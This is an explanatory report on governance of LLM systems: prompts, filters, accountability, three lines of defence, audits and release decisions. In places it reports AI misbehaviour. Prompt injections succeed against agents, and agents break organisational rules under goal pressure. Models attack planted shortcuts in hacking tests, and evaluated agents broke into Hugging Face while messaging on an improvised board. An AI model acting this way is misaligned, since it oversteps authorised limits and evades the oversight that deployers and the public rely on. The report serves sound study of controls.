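# Organisational and accountability measures for controlling large language model systems

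## Why prompts and filters are not enough, and what accountability means

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of writing to produce text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Companies, hospitals, banks and public offices use these models to answer customers, summarise records, write software and carry out tasks through other programs. They steer the models mainly with written instructions and use software to block unwanted text, but both methods sometimes fail. Organisational and accountability measures consist of a person responsible for the system, a decision on whether to put it into use, limits on what it may access, records, audits, a procedure for handling incidents, and legal and financial consequences for the firms and people involved. How much organisations must rely on these measures depends on how often instructions and filters fail,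 and on whether better engineering could prevent those failures.

### How an LLM system is put together

An *LLM system* is a large language model together with the instructions, data, tools, software and people through which it reaches customers or employees. Suppose a bank's website has an assistant that answers questions about accounts and can start refunds. A *developer* trained the model, decided what it should refuse, and sells access to it. An *integrator* wrote the standing instructions, connected the model to the bank's documents and refund software, and built the chat window. The bank, as the *deployer*, chose to offer the assistant and decided which employees would handle complaints. The customer typing a question is the *user*. One firm often fills two of these roles, and sometimes three. Because the assistant can start refunds, it is also an *agent*, an LLM system that takes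 actions through tools as well as writing text.

*LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of research on accountability for LLM applications, matches each actor to the evidence it can supply when something goes wrong. The table adapts the review's list to the four roles.

| Actor | What it contributes | What it can show when someone wants an explanation |
|---|---|---|
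| Developer | Training data, the model, its trained refusals, the decision to release it | A published description of the model, test results |
| Integrator | Standing instructions, connected data and tools, filters, interface | Application logs, reasons for design choices, a record of which documents the system drew on |
| Deployer | Purpose, rules of use, staff roles, power to override | Policies, a list of who holds which role, audit trails |
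| User | The task, its wording, what happens with the answer | Review notes and sign-off from a professional; complaints from a customer |

None of the four sees the whole system. The developer does not know which tools the bank connected, and the bank cannot inspect the training data. Developers also update models, and integrators change documents and instructions after launch, so the system may differ a week after an inspector examines it. Chaturvedi and colleagues think accountability fails most often at the boundary between the developer and everyone downstream, because a deployer has no authority over the developer and can only pick another model, negotiate a contract or rely on regulation. They don't count cases to support this, but it fits the way firms buy these products.

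### System prompts

A *system prompt* is a set of standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message. The bank's might tell the assistant never to start a refund above £200 or give investment advice. Developers train models to prioritise the system prompt over user messages, and both over text from web pages or files. However, the model receives all of this as one stream of text, and training makes it likely to follow that order but does not guarantee it.

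Models' tendency to follow the system message over the user has become very strong when users attack that ranking directly. In March 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, reported that its small model GPT-5 Mini followed the system message in 84% of test conflicts with a user, and in 95% after extra training. Six months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on a much larger model, gave a figure of 99.99% on a different set of tests.

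Planted instructions are harder to resist. In a *prompt injection*, an attacker hides commands in a web page, email or file that an agent will read while working. The security firm Gray Swan ran 1,810 selected prompt injections on Astra with its safeguards on. The chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeded was 8.5%, against 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder reports 2.0% after 15 attempts for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and no successes in 129 browser scenarios. Such figures depend heavily on the setting. When Anthropic tested the older Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, according to VentureBeat, all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment failed. On a graphical desktop, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Newer models do far better, but interpreting a single headline rate still requires knowing which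 setting it came from.

Agents can break a company's rules even when nobody is attacking them. The rules are mostly in handbooks, procedures and warnings on software screens, and an agent has to find and follow them while it works toward its goal. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 open models, which anyone can download, in seven imaginary organisations with staff directories, documents and chat. In each of 97 scenarios, the agent could fully reach its goal only by breaking a rule. A finance procedure might require two signatures before a payment, while the payment tool showed that one was still missing. The models broke the rule in 4.7% of runs when the user stated it in the request, and in 32.2% when it appeared only in an internal document. Telling the agent to see the job through, and automatically reminding it whenever it stopped early, raised these rates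 to 8.5% and 43.6%.

The agents had almost always seen the rule before they broke it. In 98.3% of the document-rule violations under that added pressure, the rule had appeared in the agent's working text before it first used a work tool. In 87 of 98 such runs that a second model examined, the agent had written the rule down before breaking it. Violation rates varied widely between models. GLM 5.3 broke document rules in 1.0% of the pressured runs, and gpt-oss-120b did so in 89.7%. Every scenario made the rule and the goal incompatible, so these rates apply to such conflicts and not to a working day as a whole.

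Models are more likely to follow a rule when it is in the prompt, but putting every rule there also has limits. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) describes an experiment in which five models wrote short essays under 10 to 160 simultaneous rules, all of which a program could check. At 80 rules and above, no response followed all of them. Most of the rules required using or avoiding particular words, so models might follow a bank's policy manual more or less reliably, but they clearly cannot be counted on to follow every item in a long list of instructions.

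Such failures are also easy to miss. In *MultiVerse*, Yang, Gun and colleagues (2026) gave agents errands across simulated email, calendar and payment services. When tasks included extra instructions on how to carry them out, 30.6% of failed attempts met the requirements for the outcome but broke one of those instructions. A supervisor who checked only the outcome would have passed them all. The annotators had picked tasks that a strong model failed, so the figure is better evidence of how agents fail than of how often.

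Written instructions help, but how much depends on the model. OpenAI tested its models on office tasks full of traps, with and without a written policy on when to stop and ask the user. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the policy cut the rate of unintended outcomes, such as unauthorised transactions or data leaks, from 18.8% to 8.0%. For Astra, the rate fell from 3.4% to 3.0%, and the rate of data leaks did not fall (4.3% without the policy, 4.5% with it). Germani and Spitale (2026) point out in *The Ethics of Prompt Engineering* that no wording can repair gaps in the training data or guarantee a true answer, and that telling a model to act as a cardiologist does not give it a cardiologist's expertise.

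### Filters

A *filter*, which many firms call a guardrail, is software that checks a model's inputs or outputs and blocks what breaks a rule. The simplest kind is a list of banned phrases. Many current filters are language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe. A filter can miss harmful text or block harmless text, and making it stricter usually reduces the first error but increases the second.

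*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested four freely available filters on the same items, half harmful and half harmless, with about 200 taken from each of seven public test collections.

| Filter | Harmful items missed | Harmless items blocked |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma | 50.2% | 3.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 34.5% | 4.8% |
| Aegis | 16.7% | 18.7% |
| WildGuard | 10.9% | 13.1% |

WildGuard beat Aegis on both measures, so the trade-off does not always hold. More importantly, the table's results come from an even split of harmful and harmless items, whereas harmful messages are much rarer in real traffic. If one message in a thousand were harmful, WildGuard's rates would produce 891 correct blocks, 109 misses and about 131,000 blocked harmless messages per million. The number of false alarms would probably be lower in practice, since one of Hu's collections consists of questions written to provoke them.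 Still, when harmful messages are this rare, even a small false-alarm rate means that most blocked messages are harmless, and a deployer has to decide how many customers it will turn away to catch one more offender.

A filter's accuracy also depends on the type of violation. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3 caught 85% of a curated set of violations but only 54% of instructions planted in an agent's data, with false-block rates of 9% and 10% respectively. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) reports that small versions of Llama Guard and ShieldGemma each blocked more than 98% of dangerous medical questions, and wrongly blocked 6.4% and 1.3% of ordinary clinical questions respectively. ShieldGemma missed half the harmful items in Hu's mixture. A vendor's accuracy figure therefore applies to a new deployment only to the extent that the violations there resemble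 those in the vendor's test.

### Whether a perfect filter is possible

These are all measurements of particular products, and better products may follow. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) asked in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* whether a filter could ever block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one.

Their answer depends on a concept from the theory of computation. A set of texts is *decidable* if an algorithm can take any text and always finish with a correct answer about whether it belongs to the set. For example, the set of texts that contain a phrase from a fixed list is decidable, because an algorithm can search the text for each phrase. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that the set of computer programs that eventually stop running is not decidable, because no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it will stop.

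The policy is a set B of forbidden outputs. The model can be treated as a function G(u, r) that turns a prompt u and a string of random choices r into an output, and the filter as an algorithm F(u, w) that takes a prompt u and an output w and returns "block" or "pass". If the model can produce any finite text, given the right prompt and random choices, then a perfect filter exists if and only if B is decidable.

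If an algorithm decides B, it can serve as a perfect filter. Conversely, a perfect filter gives us an algorithm that decides B. Given any text w, the algorithm tries all pairs of prompt and random choices in a fixed order until G produces w. The search must end because the model can produce every text. The algorithm then runs the filter on w with the prompt it found, and the answer is correct because the filter is perfect. So if B is undecidable, no perfect filter can exist. Every filter for an undecidable policy must in fact err on infinitely many texts, because if it erred on only finitely many, a programmer could list and correct the exceptions, and the corrected filter would decide B. A filter that lets no forbidden text through must therefore block infinitely many permitted ones.

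Policies about an output's wording are generally decidable, but policies about its effects are often undecidable. An example of the latter is a rule against outputting any program that would delete the customer database. Given any program p, a programmer can write a second program that simulates p in isolation and then deletes the database if p ever stops. A perfect filter for this rule could therefore determine whether any program stops, which Turing proved no algorithm can do. Amer and colleagues use Gödel's incompleteness theorem to reach the same conclusion about a policy that forbids all false sentences of arithmetic and allows all true ones.

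A *monitor* instead watches a program run and can stop it before its next action. If the violation is an action on a fixed list, a perfect monitor is simple. It stops the program whenever the next action is on the list, provided it can see every action and halt any of them. For the bank's assistant, software in front of the refund tool can stop every refund above £200 without judging any text. But if the harm is in a message's content, as with a misleading letter, the monitor has to judge the letter before it goes out, and it faces the same difficulty as a filter.

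The agents in Lee and colleagues' tests could break rules because the tools still accepted the forbidden commands, most often through an emergency option meant for other circumstances. A payment tool that refused every payment without a second signature would have enforced that rule regardless of the agent's reasoning. Permissions and human approval are based on this idea.

Amer and colleagues are careful not to overstate the theorem. A real model stops at some maximum length, so it can produce only finitely many texts. Every finite set is decidable, so a perfect filter for that model exists in principle, although no general method constructs one from the length limit. More important in practice, the theorem sets no minimum average error rate. For any pattern of use and any tolerance, however small, some filter blocks every forbidden output and blocks permitted outputs less often than the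 tolerance allows. Such a filter can correctly sort a finite collection of texts that covers nearly all use and block everything else. The theorem therefore does not explain why Llama Guard 3 missed a third of Hu's harmful items, which is an ordinary shortfall that engineers may well reduce.

A low average error rate is less reassuring when an attacker is searching for the cases the filter gets wrong. If a share α of uses comes from attackers, an attacker succeeds with probability σ, and each success causes a loss of at least λ, then the expected loss per use is at least α × σ × λ, however low the average error. If one session in ten thousand is hostile, and each hostile session succeeds as often as Gray Swan's 15 attempts did against Astra, a million sessions would include eight or nine successful attacks. Amer and colleagues therefore advise policymakers to write a rule about meaning or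 effect as a tolerated error rate for a stated kind of use and a stated adversary. Someone has to choose that rate and defend the choice. They also advise policymakers to say who reviews the cases the filter gets wrong.

### Accountability and its neighbours

Accountability is a relation in which an *actor* has to explain and justify its conduct to a *forum*. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, set out this standard account in 2007 for public bodies, and Chaturvedi and colleagues found that it also dominates the research on LLMs. If the bank's assistant refunds money to a fraudster, the manager who chose the refund limit may have to explain that choice to the bank's risk committee. The integrator may have to answer to the bank, and the bank to its regulator. Each of these is a separate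 relation with its own standards and penalties. The assistant is not an actor in any of them, because nobody can fine it.

People often confuse accountability with transparency, explainability and moral responsibility. A developer is transparent when it publishes information about its model, but readers may learn a great deal from that and still have no power to demand more. Explainability is how far people can trace why a model produced a given output from a given input. A complete trace of the bad refund would not show who should have set a lower limit. Moral responsibility concerns who deserves blame or praise, and it needs no forum. An engineer who noticed the flaw and kept quiet may deserve blame even if nobody ever asks about it, while the manager may have to account for a failure that no one could have foreseen.

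Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or bear a penalty. A firm can pay compensation without explaining anything, as when its insurer settles a claim, and an employee can lose a job over a failure for which no court would award damages. Courts do hear evidence, so Chaturvedi and colleagues go too far in calling liability without accountability "punishment without proof". They also define accountability more broadly, as the capacity of the whole arrangement to identify responsible actors, make them justify their choices, preserve records and provide redress, which covers much of ordinary sound management. The narrower relation is easier to check, because checking it means identifying the actor, the forum, the standard and the consequences of a poor explanation.

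LLM systems make this relation harder to maintain. A clerk who signs off a confidently worded draft may simply defer to it, in which case nobody has really made the decision. The affected customer deals first with software that responds immediately, and the people behind it become less visible. When a developer, an integrator and a deployer are all involved, each can blame another. Theorists disagree about who should answer for what.

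Trust is a person's attitude towards something they rely on, whereas trustworthiness is a property of the thing itself, which has it if it does what others count on it to do. People can trust an unreliable system or distrust a reliable one. LLM systems make misplaced trust easy because a model presents unsupported statements in the same tone as supported ones. Amer and colleagues cite a survey by Hao-Ping Lee and others in which knowledge workers with more confidence in generative AI reported putting less effort into critical thinking. Because this association is based on self-reports, the survey does not show that confidence caused the reduced effort.

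A deployer's trust in a model needs to match the evidence, which covers only the conditions tested. OpenAI planted illicit shortcuts in very hard hacking exercises to see whether its models would attack them. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack in 55.4% of cases, and Astra did so in none. OpenAI warns that this result does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary in real use. A deployer who remembers only the zero trusts Astra further than the test supports. Accountability matters here because a forum with the power to ask questions can demand the evidence and go back to someone when it proves misleading.

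### What researchers have tested so far

The August 2026 review by Chaturvedi and colleagues gives the best overview of how much researchers know about such measures. They searched five databases for peer-reviewed work from January 2022 to March 2026 and found 4,512 records, or 3,825 after removing duplicates. They then screened titles, abstracts, introductions and conclusions, and finally full texts. They kept 122 studies and added 12 regulatory and standards documents.

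The reviewers sort the mechanisms into four families. Technical controls include filters, logging, and retrieval, which supplies the model with source documents. Human oversight covers the review of outputs, escalation to someone senior, and the power to override. Organisational governance covers assigned roles, committees, audits and incident response. Documentation and traceability covers descriptions of models and data, and records of how each output was produced. The reviewers consider retrieval and logging mature, and oversight and governance moderately mature. They found no standard format for recording where an individual output came from.

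This literature has four gaps. Authors call for a human in the loop without specifying what that person reviews, when, with what information and with what authority. There are shared measures for false statements and bias, but not for whether oversight or redress works. Technical researchers and governance researchers seldom build on each other's work. Finally, few studies test the mechanisms, for example by checking whether reviewers intercept harmful outputs or whether the response to an incident leads to lasting change. Only 28 of the 122 publications were empirical case studies, while 39 were conceptual papers or surveys. The tests that do exist tend to use favourable conditions. Researchers simulate oversight instead of observing it in practice, and test filters against fixed collections of known attacks. Legal requirements are most detailed on human oversight and monitoring after launch,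 the areas where Chaturvedi and colleagues found the least evidence.

The search covered only work in English, and its main body of studies included only peer-reviewed publications, so it may have missed evidence that firms hold about their own controls. The framework that the reviewers build from these studies also assumes that a person reads each output before anyone acts on it. This limitation matters more for the systems now coming into use. The reviewers acknowledge that agents break the assumption, because an agent may complete an action before any point of review.

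## Named owners and internal checks

An organisation has to decide who is accountable for an agent before deploying it. Large firms can do this with the processes they already use for other risks. They list their systems, name a manager for each, write down who may decide what, and have colleagues outside the manager's team check the work and report to the board.

### Inventories and owners

An *inventory* is a list of the LLM systems that an organisation uses. The entry for the bank's assistant would give its purpose, the model and its developer, the data and tools it can access, and the name of its *system owner*, the person who is accountable for it. Every later check depends on this list, because risk teams and auditors cannot examine a system they do not know about.

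Some systems never get onto the list. An employee who pastes customers' complaints into a personal chatbot account is using an LLM system with no owner, no agreed limits and no log that the bank can read. Asking managers what their teams use will probably miss this, since the managers may not know. The bank is more likely to find such systems by checking expense claims, network records and updates that add AI features to software it already has. Employees will also report more tools if registering one is quick and nobody gets into trouble for it.

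The owner should be someone who runs the activity the system serves. In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, Schuett (2022) assigns the lowest level of responsibility to the managers of individual products at large AI companies, and to the senior researchers who lead projects at research laboratories. He prefers a single executive at the top, because sharing the job among several can dilute responsibility. At the bank, the head of customer service would therefore own the assistant, rather than the engineer who connected it or a committee.

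The bank also needs to write down the owner's *decision rights*, meaning which choices the owner can make alone and which need someone else's consent. The head of customer service might be free to reword the assistant's instructions but need the risk team's agreement to raise the £200 refund limit. The bank should record who can switch the assistant off immediately, too.

Naming an owner doesn't work if that person lacks the power to make decisions. If the sales director can overrule the owner on refunds, and another department controls the money for testing, the owner will be blamed for other people's decisions. Schuett noted that risks go unmanaged when the responsible person lacks the expertise, information or time to deal with them. They can also go unmanaged because nobody is responsible, or because two teams each assume the other is. He thought such gaps had probably contributed to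 some recorded AI incidents, but knew of no public data that could confirm it.

Much of what an owner needs to know comes from another company. In *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024), NTIA, a US government agency that advises on communications policy, recommends that developers tell deployers about intended uses and that deployers report back on modifications and actual effects. A named owner gives the developer someone to contact. Chaturvedi and colleagues write that LLM deployments routinely lack a named owner, though they give no rate.

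### The three lines of defence

An owner with a sales target has reasons to play down a risk, so someone else needs to assess it too. The usual arrangement is the *three lines of defence* model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors set out in 2013 and revised in 2020. The managers who run a product form the first line and manage its risks. Risk and compliance staff form the second line. They advise and monitor those managers and challenge their decisions. Internal audit, the third line, examines the work of both groups and reports directly to the board of directors, which makes it harder for the chief executive to suppress a finding.

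Suppose the head of customer service wants to raise the assistant's refund limit to £500. The risk team asks how often planted instructions triggered refunds in tests, and objects if the rate is too high or unknown. Some months later, an internal auditor checks whether the risk team asked, what it did with the answer, and whether the limit in the software matches the documented one.

Schuett proposed who should do these jobs at an AI company. Big technology firms already have risk teams and internal auditors, and he argues that they should extend those teams' work to cover harm to society, since a separate AI risk team could blur responsibility. Smaller laboratories may have to create both functions. He would generally not give the risk team's job to existing safety, ethics or policy teams, who rarely think of themselves as risk managers. Lawyers belong to the first line if they must ensure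 that a product complies with the law, and to the second if they only write opinions on it.

Much of the criticism Schuett collects concerns the risk team. Its members may work too closely with the people making money and come to share their appetite for risk, or may lack the skill to question an engineer. They may also fail to notice that they see only what managers choose to show them. These problems get worse when the risk team reports to the head of the product it is checking. An analyst can still write an objection, but a boss who would lose a bonus if the launch slipped may never pass it on. In Schuett's version, a chief risk officer leads the risk team and reports to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee.

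Extra layers of checking take time and can make everyone less careful. Schuett quotes Davies and Zhivitskaya, two scholars of financial regulation, who warn that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is".

The model spread widely after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, when banking regulators began to recommend it. In a 2021 survey of 415 heads of internal audit in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, 88% said that their organisation used it, and the figure for financial institutions was 96%. In a larger 2015 survey covering 166 countries, 75% of the internal audit professionals who knew the model said that their organisation used it. These figures cover the general structure, which an organisation can have without naming an owner for any LLM system. In 2022 Schuett found no sign in public documents that the big technology companies or the AI laboratories had adopted the model.

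He also found no high-quality study of whether the three lines model reduces risk. The evidence on internal audit alone is somewhat better. In a survey of 37 heads of internal audit at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of unaudited units. Perceptions are weak evidence, since a manager who has just been audited has reason to feel reassured. Other studies link internal audit to stronger controls and to preventing and detecting fraud. Past scandals are slight evidence against the three lines model, although the firms involved may have applied it badly. It seems sensible for a bank that already uses the model to extend it to LLM systems, but how the bank does this probably matters much more than what the structure is called.

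### Internal audit

Non-executive directors work part-time and learn most of what they know about a company from the executives they oversee. Internal auditors give them another source of information. Schuett (2023) argues in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that the companies building the most capable models need internal auditors, partly because dangerous abilities can emerge undetected. He acknowledges that audits add friction, that senior managers can capture the auditors, and that the benefits depend on people who can recognise when a practice isn't working.

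*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares three things these auditors could examine. Auditing the model itself, for example by checking whether tests for dangerous abilities reflect its real behaviour, gives the most direct evidence, but it costs the most and goes out of date fastest as attackers find new methods. Audits of the surrounding systems, such as access controls and logs, need fewer AI specialists and stay valid for longer. Audits of governance, such as who can override a safety decision, are the cheapest and stay valid longest. These rankings are the paper's judgements rather than measurements, but they suit a deployer like the bank, which can inspect its own permissions and committees but not the model's training.

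Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major model releases come roughly every 110 days, so a yearly audit would happen only about once every three releases. They favour auditing different things at different intervals. They also see advantages in employing a chief auditor who brings in outside specialists, because the company can then limit who sees its most sensitive technical information. In late 2025 they found little evidence that anyone was checking developers' company-wide governance in this way. Most checks covered particular model tests or information security. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI now requires signatories to assign responsibility for assurance about their risk management and to report the results to the board or its equivalent, but they can choose who does the work.

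Employees can audit a single product, which is different from having an internal audit department. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) sets out a procedure for such an audit, which runs during development and finishes before launch. A dedicated team of employees leads the audit and works with the people building the product.

| Stage | What the auditors do | Main documents |
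|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Establish what the product is for, whom it could harm and which company principles apply | Ethical review, social impact assessment |
| Mapping | Find out who built what, interview them and begin a list of possible failures | Map of people and components, interview findings |
| Artifact collection | Gather the product team's documents and chase missing ones | Checklist, descriptions of the model and its data |
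| Testing | Try to make the product fail, giving priority to the most serious risks | Test results, chart of each risk's likelihood and severity |
| Reflection | Compare the results with the principles and agree repairs | Repair plan, development history, summary report |

The list of possible failures links the stages of the audit. Safety engineers call it a *failure modes and effects analysis*, and aircraft and medical-device makers have long used it. At the mapping stage, the auditors of the bank's assistant might list a refund to a fraudster as a possible failure and ask who chose the £200 limit and why. During testing, they would hide instructions in a customer's letter and see whether the assistant paid out. At the end, they might recommend lowering the limit or not launching the assistant.

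Raji and colleagues illustrate the method with two invented clients. One wants a photo booth that takes a picture when it detects a smile. The auditors realise that it could exclude autistic people and people from cultures with different customs about smiling, and suggest more varied training photographs and an opt-in setting. The other client wants software to screen reports of child abuse, where a false alarm could separate a family and a missed case could result in a child's death. In this case, the audit might lead the company to cancel the project. The examples explain the method well, but they can't show that it catches problems an ordinary product review would miss.

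The procedure also leaves some hard choices to the company. It does not cover how to select systems for audit, which is one reason for having an inventory. If a product makes more errors for one group of people than another, the company must decide how large a difference is acceptable. Raji and colleagues admit that auditors share an interest with their employer, and that an audit can turn into reputation management. When the company is a deployer, many of the documents it would want to collect belong to the developer.

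### Frameworks and certificates

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued its *AI Risk Management Framework* in January 2023, with recommendations under the headings Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Under Govern, it recommends that organisations document roles and lines of communication, keep an inventory of their AI systems, and have senior executives take responsibility for decisions about AI risk. The framework is voluntary, although Chaturvedi and colleagues point out that federal purchasing guidance and state legislation have given it practical force. It leaves each organisation to decide who holds which role. A draft of NIST's companion playbook suggested the three lines model but, as Schuett observed, did not explain how to set it up.

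ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023, sets firmer requirements for organisations that choose to follow it. It describes a *management system*, meaning the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to run its AI work. Top management must assign and communicate responsibilities and authority, and the organisation must carry out internal audits and management reviews. An independent body can then certify that the organisation meets the standard.

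A certificate shows that a qualified outsider examined the management system within a stated scope and found that it conformed. It is weak evidence that a particular assistant gives correct answers, or that its owner would prevail in a disagreement with the sales director. Chaturvedi and colleagues describe the evidence on adoption as thin, since accredited certification began only in 2024–2025. They also warn that a committee can exist and meet without any record that it changed a deployment decision. A customer would probably learn more about whether the structure works from the minutes of a meeting at which the committee refused something than from a certificate.

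### Two developers and a bank

Anthropic and OpenAI have each designed a structure for managing severe risks, such as a model that helps people make biological weapons. The table compares these structures with the standard three-lines arrangement at banks, though individual banks vary it.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership | Manager of the service, within limits that executives set |
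| Who challenges the decision from inside | Staff who comment on risk reports | Safety Advisory Group | Risk and compliance teams |
| Who checks on the board's behalf | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust receive reports directly | Safety and Security Committee | Internal audit, reporting to the audit committee |

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect on 8 July 2026 makes one staff member, the Responsible Scaling Officer, responsible for carrying it out. The post has existed since the policy's first version, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research centre GovAI. The officer approves relevant decisions on developing and deploying models, reviews major contracts, oversees the resources for the policy and settles questions of interpretation. The officer and the chief executive together approve the company's risk reports, then send their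 decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees that elects part of the board. The board and the Trust must give explicit approval only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risks other developers already create.

This officer has the authority that a nominal owner lacks, but the same person approves decisions, oversees compliance and interprets the rules, work that a bank would divide between a manager and a risk team. Anthropic has added some checks on the officer. At least 200 employees see each risk report in full, and staff can report breaches to someone else. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were sound.

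OpenAI divides the work more. Under its April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company recommends safeguards, senior leadership accepts or rejects them, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, left the committee in September 2024, when it gained the power to delay launches. The committee now belongs to the board of the nonprofit foundation that controls the company. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, told the Associated Press (in Fortune, 2025) that it covers the whole range of safety and security issues, well beyond existential dangers.

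The committee has used its power. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, cites Kolter's court testimony that the committee twice formally requested a delay to a model, and that its requests for information delayed other models. Kolter said the company did not push back. This testimony is better evidence than a certificate could provide, although the public does not know which models the committee delayed or why.

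OpenAI's written rules on who decides what are less settled. The April 2025 framework predates the restructuring and omits the committee's power to stop a deployment. In May 2026 OpenAI added its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it uses to meet legal requirements and describes as a companion to the older document. Not For Private Gain objects that the new framework, whose breach can bring penalties under Californian law, does not give the Safety Advisory Group the job of judging whether safeguards are sufficient. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that in August OpenAI said it would rewrite the older framework after its Astra model neared a critical threshold for cyberattack ability. Outsiders also cannot easily tell who assesses the risks. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times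 reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says that the team remains.

A bank's structure covers everyday losses such as a mistaken refund, whereas Anthropic's policy covers only catastrophic risk. Banking supervisors also expect banks to have this structure, and some writers count the supervisors as a fourth line of defence. For directors, though, the more important difference may be access to information. A bank's part-time directors have an internal audit department that reports to them. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that OpenAI's foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, and noted that Kolter was the only foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board. Later in September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation appointed the alignment researcher Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. Because Christiano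 attends the company's board only as a non-voting observer, his appointment makes the committee more independent, but it does not give the committee staff.

Events inside OpenAI that summer show how much a committee may need to find out. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. According to Not For Private Gain, an OpenAI team had noticed agents exchanging messages on an improvised board as early as May, but did not understand the significance. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to the evaluation and advised that it did not need to be stopped. The group could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about these earlier warnings.

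## Approval before release and before changes

A committee can refuse a launch only if someone has to ask for its consent and show it the evidence. Organisations arrange this through a *release decision*, which is a recorded decision about whether a system or a change to it may go into use, made by someone with the power to refuse.

### How a release decision works

A written rule should require the head of customer service, who owns the bank's assistant, to get approval before launching it and before giving it a new tool, changing its model or opening it to a new group of customers. Without such a rule, the owner decides what needs approval, usually with a deadline approaching.

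The owner then submits evidence. Test results show how often the assistant made wrongful refunds, and under what conditions. A *risk report* also describes the safeguards and estimates the remaining risk. A *safety case* is an argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each step. The bank might claim that a fraudster could take at most £1,000 before an employee looked into it, because the refund tool rejects anything above £200 and freezes an account after five refunds. Its evidence might be that engineers tried to get past both limits and failed. A sceptical reader could still ask what happens if the fraudster controls ten accounts. The loss could then reach £10,000, so the claim is false even though the tool passed every test. With only a list of test scores, the reader would probably have missed the assumption that each fraudster has one account.

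The bank should fix its threshold before it sees the results, because it may otherwise be tempted to set the threshold just above whatever failure rate the tests found. The threshold also determines how much testing is enough. If a planted instruction triggers a refund with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1% and n = 300, that is about 5%. Seeing no failures in 300 attempts therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 1%. A bank that tolerates one failure in a thousand needs about 3,000 attempts without a failure, and real attackers may succeed more often than its testers.

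Someone outside the owner's team then approves the launch, refuses it, or approves it with conditions, such as a £50 refund limit for the first month. The record should identify the exact model, instructions and tools, so that people can later tell whether the system in use is the one the bank approved. It should also include the evidence, any objections, the conditions, the person who decided, and what reopens the decision, such as an incident, a failed test or an expiry date.

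### From capability thresholds to safeguards

The leading developers publish frameworks for their own release decisions, though these cover only severe risks. Each framework sets *capability thresholds*, which describe dangerous things a model might be able to do, and links them to safeguards. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* is an essay by someone who developed the idea in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It explains the original hope that a company's staff would work more urgently on certain protections if the company had declared it unsafe to train a model with some ability before those protections were in place.

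| Developer and threshold | What the model could do | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: known chemical or biological weapons | Significantly help people with a basic technical education to make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | Robust filters, exemptions only for trusted users, rewards for outsiders who find weaknesses, protection against theft of the model |
| Anthropic: automated research | Replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or dramatically speed up AI progress | Logs of all critical development work, with AI analysis of them; outside review of risk reports |
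| OpenAI: Critical cyberattack ability | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on them from a general goal | Stronger safeguards during development as well as before release |

Some of these thresholds are hard to measure. Anthropic defines "dramatically" as at least double the normal pace, or two years' progress in one. If hardware and better methods together normally multiply a model's effective computing power by 9 in a year, doubling the pace means multiplying it by 9 × 9 = 81 in a year. In July 2026 Anthropic said the threshold is not met if AI tools only make up for a slowdown elsewhere. It acknowledged that the threshold had been hard to apply.

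Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also identifies levels of ability at which a model could pose severe risks without further protection. In April 2026, Google DeepMind (2025) updated its account of the framework to add a second set of levels, called Tracked Capability Levels, in some areas. Its process already included an explicit decision on whether a risk was acceptable.

Once a model reaches a threshold, someone has to judge whether its safeguards are sufficient. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group bases its recommendation on two reports, one on the model's capabilities and one on its safeguards. Senior managers make the final decision at both OpenAI and Anthropic, so the executives who want to launch a product have much of the power to make an exception for it. Anthropic's board must approve changes to the company's policy,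 in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

### What developers have loosened and tightened

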